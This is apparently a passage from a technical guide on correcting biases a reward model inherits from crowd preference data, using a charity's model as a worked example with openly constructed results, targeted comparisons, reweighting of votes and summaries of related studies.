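If both starts share a preference that the charity's comparisons never tested, it most likely came from language-model pretraining, since both began with the same model. Skipping the votes would not remove it.

Finally, the principal may share the crowd's preference. The two-start test can't detect this, because a preference learned from the votes produces the same positive $D$ whether it is useful or harmful. Only the staff's judgements of the edited pairs can distinguish the two cases.

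### The charity's results

Suppose the charity makes 100 edited pairs for each of five traits. It scores them first, because scoring needs no labels. Two staff members would then need about 16 hours to judge every pair, half as long as the original 2,000 comparisons took. If time is short, they could judge only the pairs for traits on which a model has a strong preference or the two starts differ.

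The table gives constructed results. The last three columns show the preference $b$ in log-odds. A value of 0.8 means the model gives the edited version about a 69% chance of winning, and zero means a 50% chance.

| Edit to the draft | Staff choose the edited version | Such drafts won in the charity's training data | With votes, before fine-tuning | With votes, after | Without votes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
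| Longer | 25% | 27% | 2.0 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| More confident, weak evidence | 15% | never varied | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Formatted as a list | 75% | never varied | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| More technical terms | 30% | 65% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Reassuring opening | 35% | never varied | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Fine-tuning has corrected the taste for length. The remaining difference of 0.1 between the two starts is within the variation between runs.

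The preference for confidence is a residual prior. If three pretraining runs gave final values of 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, and six fine-tuning runs without votes averaged 0.1 with a standard error of 0.05, the difference in means would be 0.7, with a 95% interval of about 0.35 to 1.05, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. On questions with strong evidence, staff might well choose the confident version, so the model needs to learn when confidence is justified rather than simply avoid it.

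The reward model's preference for lists also comes from the votes, but the charity shares it. The model trained without votes scores answers almost the same with or without lists, so preference pretraining added a useful preference that the charity's comparisons did not.

The reward model's preference for technical terms comes from the charity's own data, and its preference for reassuring openings probably comes from the language model. A developer who tested only the final model might have attributed both to the forum data.

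Even for confidence, the votes explain only part of the model's error. The staff's 15% corresponds to log-odds of about −1.7, which is 2.5 below the model's 0.8. Training without the votes would remove only 0.7 of that difference, because the model trained without them also scores confident drafts too high.

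## Correcting a residual prior or dropping the pretraining

In the constructed results, the charity's model still favours confident drafts on questions with weak evidence. The easiest way to correct this is for staff to spend a few hours on comparisons that test this preference directly. If that isn't enough, the developer can change the mix of forum votes and repeat the preference pretraining, which takes much more computing. Dropping the votes takes no extra work, since the matched runs already include a model trained without them, but the charity would lose what its model learned from them about accuracy and relevance.

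### Comparisons that test one trait

To make a targeted comparison, the developer edits a draft to change only how confident it sounds, as far as possible, and staff choose between the two versions. The developer needs new pairs because the edited pairs that revealed the problem can't test the correction if the model has trained on them.

In the linear model, a comparison with feature difference $\Delta$, in which staff pick one draft with probability $p$, adds

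$$p(1-p)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}$$

to the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine the weights. If both drafts are equally confident, the comparison adds nothing about confidence. If confidence varies in only 50 of every 2,000 random comparisons, the charity would need 8,000 random ones, or about 124 hours of work, to get 200 that test it. Judging 200 edited pairs takes about three hours.

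Holding other traits fixed also matters, because if confidence and length have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the estimated weight on confidence is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. At $\rho = 0.9$, 200 comparisons estimate that weight about as precisely as 38 comparisons in which the two traits are uncorrelated. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) gives the related advice that a developer who controls which responses people compare should favour the comparisons that matter in the target setting.

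The effect of targeted pairs depends on their share of the training data as well as their number. Suppose the charity adds 200 pairs about confidence to its 2,000 comparisons and stops training when the crowd's influence on length has fallen to 5%. By the earlier formula for early stopping, the crowd still has 74% of the weight on confidence. The model's preference for confidence falls from 1.0 to about 0.3, while the staff's choices imply −1.7. If each confidence pair appears five times in the training data, the preference falls to about −1.1.

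The charity also needs pairs on questions with strong evidence, or the model will learn to reward every hedge. The wording of doubt should vary, or the model could learn to reward one stock phrase.

Direct evidence on reward models is mixed. Puri and Prakash reversed a strong preference with 1,000 consistent comparisons, but the corrective pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* only reduced the average mismatch with human judgements from 39.4% to 32.5%.

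### Why contested comparisons can't be the whole diet

A developer could fine-tune only on comparisons that the crowd's model gets wrong. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tests this with people from seven countries in the PRISM dataset. It starts from a general OpenAssistant reward model and calls a comparison country-specific if that model disagreed with the person's choice. The last column is calculated from the other two and the general model's accuracy.

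| Fine-tuning data | All comparisons | Model disagreed at the start | Model agreed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 0% | 100% |
| All of the country's comparisons | 62.1% | 27.4% | about 87% |
| Only those the model got wrong | 46.9% | 63.0% | about 35% |
| The same, with less weight on strong disagreements | 62.7% | 40.6% | about 78% |

Training only on the model's mistakes taught it to reverse its judgements, including the good ones. The charity should therefore mix its targeted pairs with ordinary comparisons.

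The general model disagreed with about 41% of all choices, and many of those disagreements are probably noise. The test also consists of comparisons that the starting model got wrong, so any model close to it will do badly. The 27.4% therefore doesn't mean that ordinary fine-tuning loses most of what is distinctive about a country.

The weights in the last row are

$$W = \min\big(e^{(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})/\beta},\ 1\big),$$

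where the scores come from the general model and $\beta$ controls how quickly the weight falls. With $\beta = 1$, the vitamin D pair, which the crowd's model scores 0.2 for the chosen draft and 1.2 for the other, would get a weight of 0.37. Oh and colleagues want to limit the influence of errors and extreme opinions. A charity whose staff have double-checked their contested comparisons has less reason to do this, because the rule weakens the corrections it most needs.

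### Changing the mix in image models

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, tested how far the mix of fine-tuning data can offset a pretrained bias. They used image networks and let fine-tuning change every layer. In one set of experiments, the networks had to detect features of celebrities' faces in the CelebA dataset. They measured bias as the false-positive rate for women minus the rate for men.

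With 1,024 fine-tuning images, a network pretrained to recognise gender ended up more biased than the controls on four of 11 features. The bias carried over most when a feature was hard to see and closely tied to gender in the fine-tuning data. More fine-tuning data removed the difference between pretrained models, but this took about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

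The researchers then fixed the test data so that women made up 20% of the people with eye bags, and varied that share in the fine-tuning data by either using different images or reweighting the ones they had. The table shows the results for MoCo, a public pretrained model. AUC is the chance that the network scores a random face with eye bags above a random face without them.

| Women's share of faces with eye bags | AUC, different images | Bias, different images | AUC, reweighted | Bias, reweighted |
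|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

Shifting the proportion by 10 percentage points removed about two fifths of the bias when done by using different images and a quarter when done by reweighting, with almost no loss of accuracy. On COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, a shift from 20% to 40% for images of chairs reduced the bias of another pretrained model from −0.024 to −0.002 and left its AUC at 0.84. With only 128 images of faces, the researchers needed stronger changes.

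They also studied objects underrepresented in pretraining. The target was Dollar Street, a set of household photos from many countries, and the fine-tuning set had 128 images, 10% of them from Dollar Street. A network pretrained on ImageNet reached 8.4% accuracy, compared with 13.1% for one pretrained on more geographically diverse photos. Raising the Dollar Street share to 20%, about 13 more of the 128 images, lifted the ImageNet network to 21.7%, a larger gain than the more diverse pretraining gave.

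### Why balanced data sometimes fails

In the experiments by Salman and colleagues, biases survived balanced data. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that frozen layers explain this, but the link between gender and age survived even when every layer could change. A shortage of data can't explain it either, since the balanced set had 10,000 faces.

The source task is a more likely explanation. Salman and colleagues pretrained their network on the target task itself, telling old faces from young ones, so it already used the shortcut for that task. MoCo had never learned to detect eye bags. Preference pretraining is closer to Salman and colleagues' case, because the model already ranks answers by the crowd's tastes before it is trained on any of the charity's comparisons.

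The two studies also define success differently. Salman and colleagues looked for any remaining difference from a network with an unbiased source, while Wang and Russakovsky looked for a large reduction in bias. Some of the bias Wang and Russakovsky removed came from the fine-tuning data, where most people with eye bags were men. They also tried 11 mixes to find the best trade-off. Salman and colleagues didn't try a mix that linked men with youth, although such a mix might have cancelled the shortcut.

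No experiment has varied these differences one at a time. The charity shouldn't assume a balanced set is enough. It should increase the share of targeted pairs until the reward model shows the right preference on a separate set of edited pairs.

### Filtering and reweighting the votes

A developer who has the original votes can also change what preference pretraining teaches by dropping every pair with a large difference in length, whichever response won. This is safer than dropping only the votes for much longer responses, even though staff agreed with just 45% of those votes in the audit. If only those were dropped, the shorter response would have won every remaining pair with a large difference in length, and the model would learn that shorter is always better.

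Weights allow a finer correction. Let $x$ be a prompt with two responses and $c$ the choice between them. The expected loss on the principal's comparisons can be rewritten as a weighted loss on the crowd's:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_T[\ell] &= \sum_{x,c} P_T(x,c)\,\ell(x,c)\\ &= \sum_{x,c} P_S(x,c)\,\frac{P_T(x,c)}{P_S(x,c)}\,\ell(x,c) = \mathbb{E}_S[w\,\ell].\end{aligned}$$

The weight $w$ is a density ratio, which splits into two factors:

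$$w(x,c) = \frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)}\cdot\frac{P_T(c \mid x)}{P_S(c \mid x)}.$$

The first factor corrects covariate shift and needs no labels, while the second corrects preference shift. Suppose voters choose the longer of two drafts 73% of the time and the charity's staff choose it 27% of the time. A vote for the longer draft gets a weight of $0.27/0.73 = 0.37$, and a vote for the shorter one gets $0.73/0.27 = 2.7$. The shorter draft then receives 73% of the weighted vote, which matches the staff's preference. No weights could achieve this if voters never chose the shorter draft.

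Wang and colleagues, who gave negative transfer its formal definition, estimate the ratio with a classifier called a discriminator. It receives an input with its label and outputs the probability $D$ that the example comes from the target. With equal numbers of examples from each set, the ideal discriminator gives

$$D = \frac{P_T}{P_T + P_S}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \frac{D}{1-D}.$$

An example with $D = 0.2$ gets a weight of 0.25, and one with $D = 0.8$ gets 4. The researchers call this a discriminator gate because it lets useful source examples through and holds others back.

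They added the gate to six image-classification methods and also changed the methods to use labels when matching features. Over eight transfer tasks, average accuracy rose by 4.8 to 14.0 points, depending on the method. In the hardest setting with Amazon photos as the source, they damaged 90% of the photos, and 30% of the target photos had labels. The source data lowered accuracy by 28.4 points in this setting without the gate, and raised it by 0.9 points with it.

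The benefit depended on target labels. On the Amazon task, the average gain was 0.1 points with no labelled target photos, 9.4 with 10% labelled and 16.7 with half labelled. When 30% of the source photos were damaged and 10% of the target photos had labels, the gated method reached 60.7%, far below the 85.4% from removing the damaged photos by hand. The gate by itself did less well than the full method, raising average accuracy over four settings from 61.7% to 66.0%, barely above the target-only baseline's 65.2%.

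### Why a few labels give unreliable weights

The factor for preference shift contains the principal's own choice rate, which the developer has to estimate from the principal's labels. If staff choose the shorter draft 73% of the time and the charity has 20 comparisons that test this, its estimate will usually fall between 53% and 93%. The weight on a vote for the longer draft could then range from 0.10 to 0.64. The weighted votes reproduce the charity's estimated rate, including any error, so even millions of votes add no information about its taste for length. The votes are still useful for learning about other qualities.

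A discriminator trained to separate 2,000 comparisons from millions of forum votes can also memorise the 2,000, or recognise them by their machine-written style, and give every forum vote a weight near zero. A developer can reduce this risk by capping the weights and letting them depend on only a few features, such as topic and difference in length.

### Weights learned from their effect on the target

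Two studies from autumn 2026 avoid estimating the density ratio and choose weights by their effect on the trained reward model.

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* describes a procedure that trains a reward model on weighted crowd comparisons, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss on the target, adjusts the weights and repeats. The experiments used 33,000 crowd comparisons from Chatbot Arena and target sets of about 1,700 to 6,800 comparisons on science, mathematics and code. At every size, the lowest test loss came from using 250 of the target comparisons to set the weights and training on the rest. The smallest target set is close in size to the charity's 2,000 comparisons. But the baseline added all the target comparisons to ordinary training instead of fine-tuning on them afterwards.

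Computing the weights from the text with a simple function of 4,609 parameters did about as well as learning a separate weight for each comparison. Weights learned with a model of half a billion parameters also improved one with 7 billion, so the developer can do the compute-heavy step of learning them on a small model.

The same researchers prove that weighting can succeed where fine-tuning fails. Their example is a linear regression with more features than target examples, where the source labels are right for half of the inputs and off by $\delta$ for the rest. No matter how much source data there is, the error after pretraining and fine-tuning stays above a constant times $\delta^2$, because there are too few target examples to correct every feature. Training on the best subset of the source brings the error to zero. The proof assumes that the developer can find that subset and that a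 large part of the crowd is entirely unbiased.

*Patterning in Practice* tries to correct a known bias toward style by reweighting the training pairs. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma reward model and measured how the loss on each training pair varied with the loss on parts of the benchmark RM-Bench. They used this to calculate weights meant to improve accuracy on the Hard part, where the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the right one. After retraining, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on the Hard part and fell by 14.0 on the Easy part, where style points to the right answer, while overall accuracy barely changed.

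The new weights also made performance collapse on harmless requests that a model should answer, which the researchers traced to a small group of training pairs. A more detailed target reduced the drop on the Easy part to 5.6 points and still gained 10.2 points on the Hard part, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points. The charity could use edited pairs about confidence in place of RM-Bench and test the result on a separate set, but it should expect side effects and check for them.

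A developer who can't repeat the pretraining could instead use SteerRM, a method cited in the study that removes style bias from a finished reward model without retraining it. In its main configuration, SteerRM raised a Llama-based model's score on the Hard part by 10.3 points.

### Starting from another model

Changing the crowd data wouldn't correct preferences that don't come from the votes, such as the preference for reassuring openings. Targeted comparisons might correct them, or the developer could start from a different language model.

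Christian and colleagues found that Llama, Gemma and Qwen each brought their own preferences, so switching to another language model could replace a known problem with an unknown one. The developer should fine-tune each candidate on the charity's comparisons and use each one to score the same edited pairs before choosing. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they are built on, whatever preference data they learned from. This matters little if one model writes all the charity's drafts, but it could bias a comparison between drafts from different models.

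### What the charity loses without the votes

Without preference pretraining, the model has to rely on the charity's comparisons and what it learned in language-model pretraining to spot errors. WorldPM provides the closest evidence of how much this hurts. After fine-tuning on 7,000 pairs, the model without preference pretraining was 6.7 points worse than the model with it at rejecting polished but wrong answers, but it was no worse after fine-tuning on 800,000 pairs. A charity with 2,000 comparisons is much closer to the 7,000-pair case.

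The developer may be able to keep most of this ability by using crowd data only for qualities that nobody contests. For example, the developer can keep only forum pairs whose two answers are similar in length, confidence and formatting, so that the votes depend little on those traits. Votes on mathematics questions are a good source, since WorldPM's models learned from them to recognise good answers on other subjects too. The developer can also take answers that clinicians have checked and plant an error in each, such as a wrong dose. These pairs need no votes because the correct version is better by construction.

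None of the experiments above tests this selective pretraining on a principal's contested comparisons. Matching on visible traits could miss traits that the developer never thought to measure, so the developer still needs to test the result with the same matched runs and edited pairs as before.

### Choosing a remedy

The table assumes that the charity has audited the crowd and, where it has enough comparisons, compared matched models with and without the votes.

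| Agreement with the crowd | Charity's comparisons | Effect of the votes on contested comparisons | What to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High on every main trait | A few hundred | Too few to measure | Start from the crowd and fine-tune | Experiments on general quality |
| High overall, low on one or two traits | About 2,000 | Worse | Keep the votes; add about 200 targeted pairs per trait and repeat them | Experiments on images and reward models; the numbers are judgement |
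| High overall, low on one or two traits | About 2,000 | Still worse after targeted pairs | Reweight the votes and pretrain again | Experiments on reward models; the benefit on contested comparisons is judgement |
| Low on most traits | A few hundred | Too few to measure | Use only matched forum pairs and planted errors | Judgement |
| Low on most traits | 2,000 or more | Worse | Drop the votes; add planted errors | The symbol experiment shows the harm; the remedy is judgement |
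| Any | 20,000 or more | Worse, with little gain elsewhere | Drop the votes | Experiments show shrinking gains; the cut-off is judgement |
| Any | Enough for matched runs | No worse, with gains elsewhere | Keep the votes | The charity's own test |

The charity belongs in the second row. It should begin with 200 pairs on questions with weak evidence and a similar number on questions with strong evidence. Its staff can judge these in about six hours. It should then use the same pairs to fine-tune the model trained without votes, because that model also scored confident drafts too high and may now be the better of the two.
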